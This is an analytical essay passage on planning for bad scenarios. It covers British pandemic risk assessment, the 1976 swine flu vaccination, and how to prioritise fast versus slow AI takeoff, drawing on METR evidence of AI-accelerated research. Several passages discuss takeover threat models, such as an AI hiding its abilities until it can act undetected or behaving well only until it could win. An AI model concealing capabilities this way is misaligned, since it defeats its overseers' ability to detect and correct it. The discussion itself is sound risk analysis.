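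Some people in government had noticed the neglect of prevention. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point twice in 2014 and later told Hallett that he had begun "to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment agreed that supporting decisions about prevention was an admirable aim, but didn't want that aim to make the document less agile.

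### How many bad cases can a government plan for?

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, defended the reliance on so few scenarios. She said that a government can't plan for everything that could happen, and that her staff realistically lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. The aim was to use good scenarios to identify what the country needed and then adapt quickly.

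Several departments went further and called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had both appeared within the previous twenty years, which made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest threat of its kind, and Hallett still does. She didn't fault the choice to plan for it, but she objected that it was planned for to the exclusion of everything else.

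Hallett recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. Hammond's complaint about capacity applies to this recommendation too, but officials may not need a separate plan for each scenario. Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior civil servant, told Hallett that it had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now thought in terms of flexible capabilities. A laboratory network that can test for a new virus is useful against influenza, a coronavirus or something unknown. Officials can then use the range of scenarios to find the dangers that their capabilities would fail to meet.

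Hallett also endorsed advice from the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should count for less when officials rank risks. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for resilience, argued that very unlikely events with huge effects will still have huge effects if they happen. This is true but doesn't tell a government how much to spend on them, and a planner who ignored likelihood altogether would be using maximin, with its difficulties. A better reason for the advice is that estimates for rare events are too poor to support a precise ranking. Cut-offs make this problem worse. Suppose an event has a 1 in 30,000 chance of killing all 67 million people in Britain within five years. Its expected toll is about 2,200 deaths, more than twice the expected toll of an event with a 10% chance of killing 10,000, but the 2014 rule would have excluded the first event and kept the second.

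Officials can also misread a well-chosen scenario. If they are given a single frightening scenario without a probability, some can take it for what will happen and others can dismiss it as merely the worst case. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that people would take the reasonable worst case for a forecast. In early 2020 the label seems to have had a different effect. Mark Sedwill, then the head of the civil service, said that the government was slow to act because it concentrated on whether the reasonable worst case would happen and too little on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. Hallett later found that all four UK governments knew that up to 80% of people would catch the virus in this scenario, and that they still lost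 the month of February, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

### The method since the inquiry

The UK government still uses the reasonable worst-case scenario. In its reply to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) accepted that planning should not depend on one such scenario alone and promised to give variations more prominence. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), published in July, defines the scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". It puts the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, "disease X", at 5% to 25% over five years.

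The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released extracts of the 2022 assessment, which replaced influenza with a general pandemic that could spread by any route. The assessment kept the 2011 strategy's assumptions that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which now comes to about 840,000 deaths. The Cabinet Office describes the main scenario in its online register as based on an influenza-like illness, with variations for other pathogens. The scenario still leaves out the effect of any government action.

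The plans built on the scenario have changed more. The UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), which opens the pandemic strategy published in March, calls for preparation against all five main routes of transmission, including touch, blood and insects. It treats containment as the aim at the start of an outbreak. A national exercise called Pegasus deliberately tested a scenario unlike previous pandemics. In June the government also published a separate assessment of health risks, which has one worst case for a new influenza and another for a new coronavirus, according to Pulse, a magazine for doctors. At least on paper, these changes address much of Hallett's criticism about preparing for one disease and neglecting prevention, though no pandemic has tested them yet.

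The method still excludes extremes, so it leaves out most of what concerns people who work on existential risk. Low probability doesn't obviously justify excluding them. Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1% to 3% chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival. If the estimate covers eighty years, the chance averages at least 1 in 1,600 per five-year period, well above the old threshold of 1 in 20,000.

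The 2026 strategy acknowledges that governments that act early will sometimes mount a large response to an outbreak that never becomes a pandemic. The United States did so in 1976.

### The pandemic that never came

In the first weeks of 1976, soldiers fell ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Government scientists identified a swine flu virus of the same type as the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, the physician Harvey Fineberg later told WNYC Studios. Nobody had seen swine flu in people since the 1920s, according to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), so a repeat of 1918 seemed possible.

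President Gerald Ford's administration decided to vaccinate nearly every American. Vaccination began in the autumn and reached more than 40 million people, but the disease never reappeared. Officials linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that often causes temporary paralysis and is sometimes fatal. The usual estimate is about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. The government stopped the programme and withheld its influenza vaccine, including doses meant to protect high-risk people against another strain. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, had to decide within two weeks whether to release the withheld vaccine.

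Califano asked Fineberg and the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) argued that experts had placed too much confidence in theories built on little evidence. In their view, officials had also committed themselves to more than they needed to at the time, and had not set out their uncertainties in a way that would let them reconsider. In particular, officials had treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision.

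One adviser, Russell Alexander, had suggested that the government make the vaccine but store it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He thought doctors should always be cautious about putting foreign material into the human body, especially into 200 million people at once. He also asked what information would make the group change its mind. But he spoke so mildly that some of his colleagues barely remembered him mentioning a stockpile.

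The choice between vaccinating everyone in advance and stockpiling the vaccine, as Alexander advised, was closer than it looks in hindsight. Suppose that advance vaccination would prevent 100,000 deaths in a pandemic, and that a stockpile would prevent only 80,000 because injections take time. If no pandemic comes, advance vaccination causes 400 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and the stockpile causes none. Even if each case counts as heavily as a death, vaccinating in advance is better whenever the chance of a pandemic is above about 2%. These figures are invented, apart from the 400, which nobody knew when the decision was made. Still, a health official could plausibly have put the chance at 5% in March, which on these figures would have favored vaccinating in advance.

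If a virus capable of causing a pandemic had an 80% chance of reappearing by autumn, its absence should have lowered the official's estimate from 5% to about 1%, and the stockpile would have become the better choice. Alexander's question would have required the group to say in March what evidence it expected to see by October, which would have made it harder to go ahead without that evidence.

Some of the damage lasted longer than the programme. The publisher's summary of *The Swine Flu Affair* lists legal complications, delays and "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". The calculation above leaves out this loss of credibility, which may have been the largest harm, because people have to believe the next warning too. If a government responds to every danger that has a 5% chance of happening, on average nineteen out of twenty will not happen. That can be the right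 policy, but only if the public keeps listening to warnings after so many false alarms.

### Three errors with different remedies

TEPCO prepared for a case that was too mild and Britain for one of the wrong kind, while the United States went too far to protect against a threat that didn't arrive. Planning for something worse, the lesson one might draw from Fukushima alone, would have achieved little in Britain. If officials had raised their influenza scenario from 820,000 deaths to two million, they would have planned for more mortuary space and still had no way to trace contacts on a large scale. In 1976 American officials already had the 1918 pandemic in mind, and a worse scenario would only have strengthened their case for vaccinating everyone at once.

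A cheaper partial measure was available each time. TEPCO could have taken interim precautions while it argued over the 2008 study. The British health service already used testing, tracing and isolation routinely in its programme for dangerous infectious diseases, and Hallett thought planners could have made that programme ready to expand. Alexander's stockpile would have spared 40 million people the injection. These measures would all have been useful across a range of cases, and adopting them didn't require believing that the bad case was likely.

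Partial measures work only if the danger leaves time to complete them. The first signs of an influenza pandemic may come weeks or months before its peak, so stockpiled vaccine is valuable. But a tsunami can arrive less than an hour after the earthquake, when a generator still in storage is useless. Waiting for more evidence was therefore sound in 1976 but disastrous at Fukushima, where the company had three years to act on its own study. Before deciding to hold a preparation in reserve, a planner has to compare how long it takes to deploy with how much warning she can expect.

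### Risks with no precedent

People choose cases like these because something went wrong. Governments rarely investigate why a sea wall held or why a ministry bought the right amount of vaccine, so the three cases can't show how often planning for a chosen bad case fails. They also can't show that each choice was a mistake when it was made. If the chance of a pandemic in 1976 really was 5%, even a sound decision to prepare for one would most likely have been followed by no pandemic and embarrassment for everyone involved.

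Hindsight also makes the right scenario look easier to find. In Japan, an internal study had described a wave of more than 10 metres, and in Britain, doctors had seen two new coronaviruses. Even in 1976, officials could compare the Fort Dix outbreak with a pandemic within living memory. The inquiries mostly examined whether institutions had acted on evidence they already had. Someone preparing for a catastrophe that has never happened has to choose a scenario without such evidence, and no inquiry has tested how well people do that.

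We can't reliably estimate the risk of extinction from humanity's long survival. The UK has faced six major pandemics since 1900, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur. But nobody would be alive to record a human extinction, so we would find none in our past whether the danger had been small or we had been lucky. Our past survival is also least informative about dangers that new technology has only recently made possible.

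The lack of a second attempt also changes how the three errors compare. With extinction at stake, planning for a case that is too mild or of the wrong kind could be an irreversible mistake, whereas people could usually recover from a false alarm. This is a reason to accept more false alarms than a health ministry would, but not an unlimited number. Some precautions against AI, for example, could themselves do lasting harm, and a planner who has lost the public's trust may be unable to prepare for a real danger.

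## Should planners assume a fast AI takeoff?

Many preparations against AI, like a stockpile of vaccine against an epidemic, help only if there is time to use them. Forecasts of how long an AI takeoff would last range from hours to decades. The best-known dispute is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, it grew out of a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, the economist who modelled refuges. Hanson expected a gradual change over decades or centuries, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky thought it would take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", though he put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

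### Christiano's test

Christiano stated his view as a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean growth nearly seven times as fast as today's. The prediction concerns whether growth builds up in stages, which is slightly different from how long a takeoff lasts, so a takeoff could match the prediction and still be over within a few years.

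His main reason is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention slightly earlier. If a superintelligent AI would transform the economy, a somewhat weaker one should already have changed it a good deal.

Yudkowsky rejected both the reason and the test. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He argued that weaker systems might be impressive without noticeably affecting the economy, because regulators would keep self-driving cars off the road, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time when approval takes most of it. An AI that meant harm would also have a reason to hide its abilities. If it could conceal only 95% of what it was doing, it would wait to act until it could conceal everything. The public would then notice little before the catastrophe, even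 if the AI's abilities had grown smoothly.

He also doubts that smooth progress in a technology brings smooth progress in its effects. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared this to a company that makes excellent products for years before it remembers to open a sales department. Its sales would leap, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI developers are looking hard for anything that makes their systems more useful, so they should leave fewer such gaps. Yudkowsky replied that evolution still shows that a fairly small change to a brain can make it useful in a great many fields at once, and that an AI developer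 could come across a similar change.

### When improvement feeds on itself

Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought AI would help to build better AI. Christiano argued that before any system is great at this, there will be systems that are mediocre at it, so the acceleration should be gradual. Yudkowsky said that feedback loops don't behave that way, and gave the example of a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 more but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001 more.

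Arithmetic partly supports each of them. After ten generations of neutrons, the two reactions differ by only about 2%, so an observer could hardly tell which one will die out. After a thousand generations, one has shrunk to 37% of its starting level and the other has grown to 272%. But a loop just above 1 grows slowly. At 1.001 it takes 693 generations to double, which would be 173 years if each generation of AI took three months to build. At 1.5 it would double in about five months. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on how far above 1 the loop gets and how long each cycle lasts.

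Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing because he saw no equivalent in AI research to the loss of neutrons. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the equivalent as research getting harder as researchers use up the easier discoveries. Progress amplifies itself only while the feedback is stronger than this difficulty. In that model, the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration, which favours Yudkowsky, but rising difficulty can also end the amplification later, which favours Christiano.

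Alexander mostly sided with Christiano. He wrote that a traveller who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau needs positive evidence before believing in a huge cliff just out of sight. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance, though the figure had fallen by about 4% after the debate. Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find an earlier test of their disagreement, because Yudkowsky also expects steady progress right up to the takeoff.

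### What each speed leaves time for

Alexander set out what the two speeds imply for people trying to prepare.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Plain to everyone before the danger is extreme | Very little; most people may still think advanced AI is decades away |
| Trial and error | Researchers can test weaker systems and correct what fails | Safety methods have to be ready in advance, without experiments |
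| Control | Spread among many companies and governments | Held by whoever builds the first such AI |
| Most useful work now | Building the capacity to steer governments and companies | Getting the technical details of alignment right |

The fast column has one advantage. A careful team that got there first could do everything properly without having to persuade any government.

The slow-takeoff column may look better than it should, because governments can fail to act on a warning. Yudkowsky gave the example of Covid-19, when nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once rich countries had most of the doses they needed, and politicians didn't even discuss many measures he thought obvious. Britain's delay in February 2020 lends his argument some support.

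Researchers also disagree about how much trial and error would help. Some alignment researchers care about a slow takeoff mainly because it would give them a few years with AI systems roughly as capable as people. They could catch those systems misbehaving, test remedies, and put the systems to work on alignment. One of these researchers guessed that three such years would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by about two-thirds. Pessimists reply that people will still eventually have to trust a system strong enough to defeat them, based on evidence from systems too weak to do so. One compared this to raising a dragon, which has to be tame the first time it is able to burn down the city, however long it took to grow.

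The dragon argument shows that people would still need to get something right the first time in a slow takeoff, but it doesn't show that they would probably fail. Engineers often succeed with a machine in a place where they have never tested it, if that place is like the test site in the ways that matter. AI is a harder case because a system might behave well only until it could win. Even so, researchers should learn more about that possibility from several years of experiments than from a few days of them.

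### The case for working on the fast one first

Any work unfinished when a fast takeoff begins will probably stay unfinished, whereas people who start late can still help in a slow one. This is the best reason for Yampolskiy's advice to prepare for the worst case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) similarly argues against waiting for proof, since by then it could be too late to prepare.

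An early researcher also adds more progress if few others will join later. Suppose 100 people work on alignment before a fast takeoff, while a slow takeoff would alarm governments into raising the number to 1,000. If each doubling of effort brings the same amount of progress, one more person adds about ten times as much in the first case as in the second.

But people who prepare for a fast takeoff don't know how the dangerous systems will be built and can't test their ideas on anything similar. If that makes nine tenths of their work irrelevant, the tenfold advantage is gone. Whether early work is worth more in a fast takeoff therefore depends on the kind of work. General results about how to detect deception are more likely to stay useful if the technology changes than a safety method that fits only one kind of model.

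### How probable does it have to be?

A planner can compare these considerations with one number. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, and assume that any other takeoff is slow. Let r be the leverage of effort in a fast takeoff divided by its leverage in a slow one. If a unit of work aimed at the slow takeoff is worth 1 when that takeoff occurs, its expected value is 1 − p. A unit aimed at the fast takeoff has an expected value of p × r. The fast takeoff deserves priority when

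p × r > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + r)

| Leverage in a fast takeoff, relative to a slow one (r) | Probability above which fast deserves priority |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9% |

Someone who agrees with Christiano that the chance is one in three should therefore prioritize a fast takeoff only if effort there does more than twice as much good. Yampolskiy's advice omits this condition. It is sound if r is high, but bad if a fast takeoff is so hopeless that preparation achieves almost nothing.

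The logistic model, in which leverage peaks at even odds, gives a rough idea of where r might lie. The survival figures here are invented.

| Baseline survival, slow takeoff | Baseline survival, fast takeoff | r | Probability above which fast deserves priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.08 | 93% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.56 | 64% |
| 90% | 20% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 95% | 30% | 4.4 | 18% |

The top row assumes that a fast takeoff is almost certainly fatal and a slow one could go either way, so nearly all the useful work is in preparing for a slow one. People who think the fastest takeoffs are unsurvivable give this reply. The bottom row assumes that a slow takeoff is already nearly safe.

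### A slow takeoff may not be safe

Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, thinks a slow takeoff would probably end badly too. His *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes nearly everything optimists hope for: experiments on near-human systems are informative, the early superintelligences are fairly kind, and defensive technology catches any AI that tries to run out of control. But it also assumes that nobody solves alignment completely and that no single authority governs the world. Under these conditions, Arnold still expects most biological humans to die, or to die out, within 10 to 80 years.

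Arnold argues that digital minds will compete for resources. They can copy and modify themselves, and at least a few lineages will try to take as much as they can. The greediest will end up with the most resources and descendants. This does little harm while the solar system has plenty to spare. When resources run short, minds that leave room for slow and weak beings like us will lose ground to those that don't. If these minds live hundreds or thousands of times as fast as people do, many generations of such change could happen in one calendar year. Arnold says he is only moderately confident. A reader objected that someone watching the first steam engines in 1712 could not have planned for everything that followed, and that attempts to do more than muddle through could make things worse.

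If Arnold is right, the slow takeoff belongs nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Lowering its baseline survival from 95% to 50%, while keeping the fast takeoff's at 30%, cuts r from 4.4 to 0.84 and raises the threshold from 18% to 54%. This weakens the case for planning around a fast takeoff. But Arnold concludes that people would have to solve deep alignment problems early in a slow takeoff too, so much of the technical work for a fast takeoff remains as important as before.

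In a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Arnold added that a gradual takeoff is harder to plan for because minor breakthroughs keep changing what is possible. A plan that made sense at the start might be useless by the time anyone could carry it out.

### Following the likeliest threat

Some people who have studied Yudkowsky's arguments find them unconvincing and say they will work on whichever threat they consider most probable. One of them put the chance of a fast takeoff at 1% to 5%. Working on the most probable threat is correct as a general rule only if r is 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. But at odds as low as 1% to 5%, planning for a slow takeoff is the right choice under almost any assumptions. At 5%, r would have to exceed 19 to change that choice. In the logistic model, this requires a slow takeoff to be nearly 99% safe, even if the chance of surviving a fast one is 50%.

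A change in the probability of a scenario can change the value of preparing for it by a much larger factor than it changes the value of other work. Moorhouse made this point in reply to a critic of his paper who thought an AI takeover was close to certain. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% should value work against it 60 times as highly as someone who puts it at 1%, but should value other work about 0.4 times as highly. Similarly, a planner who raises her probability of a fast takeoff from 5% to 50% has ten times as much reason to prepare for it, but still has more than half as much reason as before to prepare for a slow one.

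### Work that helps at either speed

Alexander advised preparing for both scenarios. He thought people working on AI risk were shorter on ideas than on money or staff, so they should carry out any good idea for either scenario and argue about the odds only when they faced a real trade-off.

The threshold formula can account for work that is useful at both speeds. Suppose that a reliable test of an AI's honesty would add four percentage points to the chance of survival in a fast takeoff and one point in a slow one. A new regulator would add nothing in a fast takeoff and two points in a slow one. Choosing the test over the regulator gains four points if takeoff is fast and loses one if it is slow, so r is 4 and the threshold is 20%. A planner who overlooked the test's value in a slow takeoff would calculate an r of 2 and a threshold of 33%. If the test did at least as much good as the regulator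 even in a slow takeoff, the planner could choose it without estimating p at all.

Some policies would help in one takeoff scenario and hurt in the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid burst of AI progress, could be made more manageable by starting it sooner. Developers would use up the easy software improvements now, leaving fewer for AI systems to find all at once. A reader called the idea reckless because nobody knows when AI will begin to improve itself. Suppose the policy would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points if takeoff is slow and lower it by six if takeoff is fast. It would be worth trying only if the chance of a fast takeoff is below 25%, so the planner needs the best estimate of that chance she can get.

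### Estimates for a software explosion

Most recent estimates concern the feedback loop that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automated AI research, the loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. These figures cover only software improvements, and more computing power could add to them.

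A large explosion of this kind might begin with 30,000 AI researchers as good as the top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and end with 30 million far more capable researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. But Forethought presents the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in its specific numbers. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a co-author conceded to readers that the true uncertainty is wider than the model's, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

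A fast takeoff deserves priority if r is above 4 when its probability is 20%, or above 0.67 when its probability is 60%. These probabilities are for different events, so a planner has to decide which event she would count as a fast takeoff. Both also assume that AI has already taken over AI research. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of that, the probabilities fall to 14% and 42%, and r has to be above 6.1 or 1.4 respectively.

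In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others warned that the world isn't ready for an intelligence explosion. The time to act could run out once AI begins improving itself, according to Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). The Centre for the Governance of AI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* explains the mechanism. Only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

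Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) were more cautious that month in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They modelled AI progress as a network of feedback loops and measured the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so one weak link can hold back all of it. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by themselves, but are getting stronger. They also say AI might get better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

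### How much has AI sped up research so far?

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Despite this steep rise, the effect on speed could still be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. In practice AI also helps people with the other tasks, and Anthropic's own estimates that autumn were higher, though still less than double the old pace. The estimate was at least 1.5 times the old pace in one model's technical documentation and 1.7 times in another's.

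The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

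*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the explanation. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

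Employees who used the best internal model gave a much higher figure for themselves in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The polls and the company-wide estimate could both be right, though. If AI made people twelve times as fast at 55% of the work and didn't help with the rest, the company would get work done about twice as fast.

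Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports that some researchers at rival companies complained of a lack of rigour, or noted that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training compute only partly answers the second point, since companies also use compute to run experiments and the AI systems that assist their staff.

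Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That was a change of method, which can speed up progress once without causing further acceleration. METR likewise thought that factors other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025.

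### From a doubled pace to a fast takeoff

Doubling the pace of research does not by itself produce a fast takeoff. Suppose AI would take ten years at the old pace to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. At a steady double pace, it would take five years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, it would take a little over two years, and if the pace doubles every three months, about one year. To finish in six months, the pace would have to double about every five weeks.

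The evidence is weakest on whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next twelve months, but it said it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. One doubling, measured with a wide margin of error, is a weak basis for extrapolation.

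A smooth extrapolation could also underestimate the speed of takeoff. When AI does 90% of the work, the remaining human tasks limit the speed-up to tenfold, but at 99% the limit is a hundredfold. If AI gets from 90% to 99% in a few months, research could speed up enormously in that time, after years in which the gains looked moderate. Christiano would answer that the speed-up still passes through every stage. That is true, but it helps planners only if each stage lasts long enough for them to act.

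Developers already treat a fast takeoff as a near possibility. Hyperdimensional reported that Anthropic, in a filing before its planned share sale, said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI's documentation of 17 November rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement. Such a rating describes what a model may be able to do, not how quickly a takeoff would follow.

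Yudkowsky had suggested that AI might be mediocre at self-improvement for only a month, or even an hour, before it became great at it. As of 2026, AI has been giving real but limited help with self-improvement for many months, as Christiano predicted. A leap to superintelligence within hours, with no useful precursor, therefore looks less plausible than it did in 2021. An explosion that packs several years of progress into several months looks more plausible, because the feedback loop it needs has started to work. This difference matters to a planner as much as the total probability of a fast takeoff, because a leap within hours may well be unsurvivable, while the slower explosion leaves some time to react and some evidence to react to. Even if she keeps her overall estimate of a fast takeoff at 20%, shifting probability from the leap to the slower explosion raises r.

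But she may not see that evidence in time. TheZvi noted that someone looking only at the models Anthropic had released could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration became hard to deny only when METR added scores from unreleased models, which it had because Anthropic invited it in.

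## Should planners assume that advanced AI arrives soon?

Planners need separate estimates of when a takeoff will start and how fast it will be, because the start date determines how much work people can finish before the danger begins, and the speed determines how much they can still do afterwards. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's research had roughly doubled is evidence about both.

The timing and speed of takeoff are probably correlated. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor give two reasons to expect a later takeoff to be slower. If each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, AI will take longer to reach human ability and also longer to far surpass it. A later takeoff is also more likely to depend on producing more chips, which takes longer than improving software.

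Suppose a planner thinks advanced AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and that the chance of a fast takeoff is 50% if it does but only 15% if it arrives later. Her overall probability of a fast takeoff is then 25.5%, and early arrival accounts for 59% of that. If she prepares for a fast takeoff, she is mostly preparing for an early one, even if she hasn't thought about dates.

### Few researchers now, many later

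The usual argument for planning around an early date is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each of them makes a larger difference. There is a similar argument for planning around a fast takeoff.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave nearly the opposite advice in an early paper on the question, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked when an hour of work does the most good, and mostly favoured doing the research later because it is hard to tell far in advance what work will help. A researcher who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn afterwards that the danger came from something else, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

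The benefits of recruiting people, training them and correcting a field's direction accumulate, so Ord thought this work could be worth ten times as much if people did it early. He recommended more of it over the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that. He made an exception for research that has to happen in sequence, which needs to start earlier, though he was unsure by how many years.

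This advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He suggested that an hour spent building a movement could yield a hundred hours of later work. A movement that grows by 20% a year multiplies early effort about a hundredfold in 25 years, but only two and a half times in five. If AI arrives soon, recruitment won't have time to produce most of the benefit Ord expected.

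### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what to do when nobody knows the deadline. He compared a problem S, in which people face roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with a problem L, in which they face it 20 to 70 years ahead. He assumed that the chance of solving either rises with the logarithm of the work done on it, which is reasonable when nobody knows how hard a problem is. One more unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will have received by its deadline. This gives

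value of work on S ÷ value of work on L = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem and n is how relevant today's work will be to it. Nearsightedness, Ord's reason for delaying work, favours the early scenario in this case, because people have a better idea of what will help if AI arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

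| Ratio | Estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

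In that model, work done today has no effect on how much others do later. In Cotton-Barratt's second model, at the other extreme, work on each problem attracts more work, so both fields grow exponentially. Someone who adds 1% to all the work done so far will still have added 1% at the deadline, whenever it comes. The ratio therefore depends only on the probabilities and on how much work each problem has already had, not on the date. The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which favours later arrival by about half.

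Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He took them as weak support for more work on early arrival, and as stronger support for the view that neither problem is hundreds of times more valuable to work on than the other. The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest, so the inputs hardly allow a firmer conclusion.

His first ratio has also changed since 2015. His early period ends in 2035, and several forecasters now give AI of roughly this kind an even chance of arriving before then. A planner who agrees with them, and who expects the AI to arrive later if it doesn't arrive by then, would replace 0.22 with 1. If nothing else has changed, that raises the first result from 3.3 to 15. But far more people now work on the early problem, so the third ratio has probably fallen.

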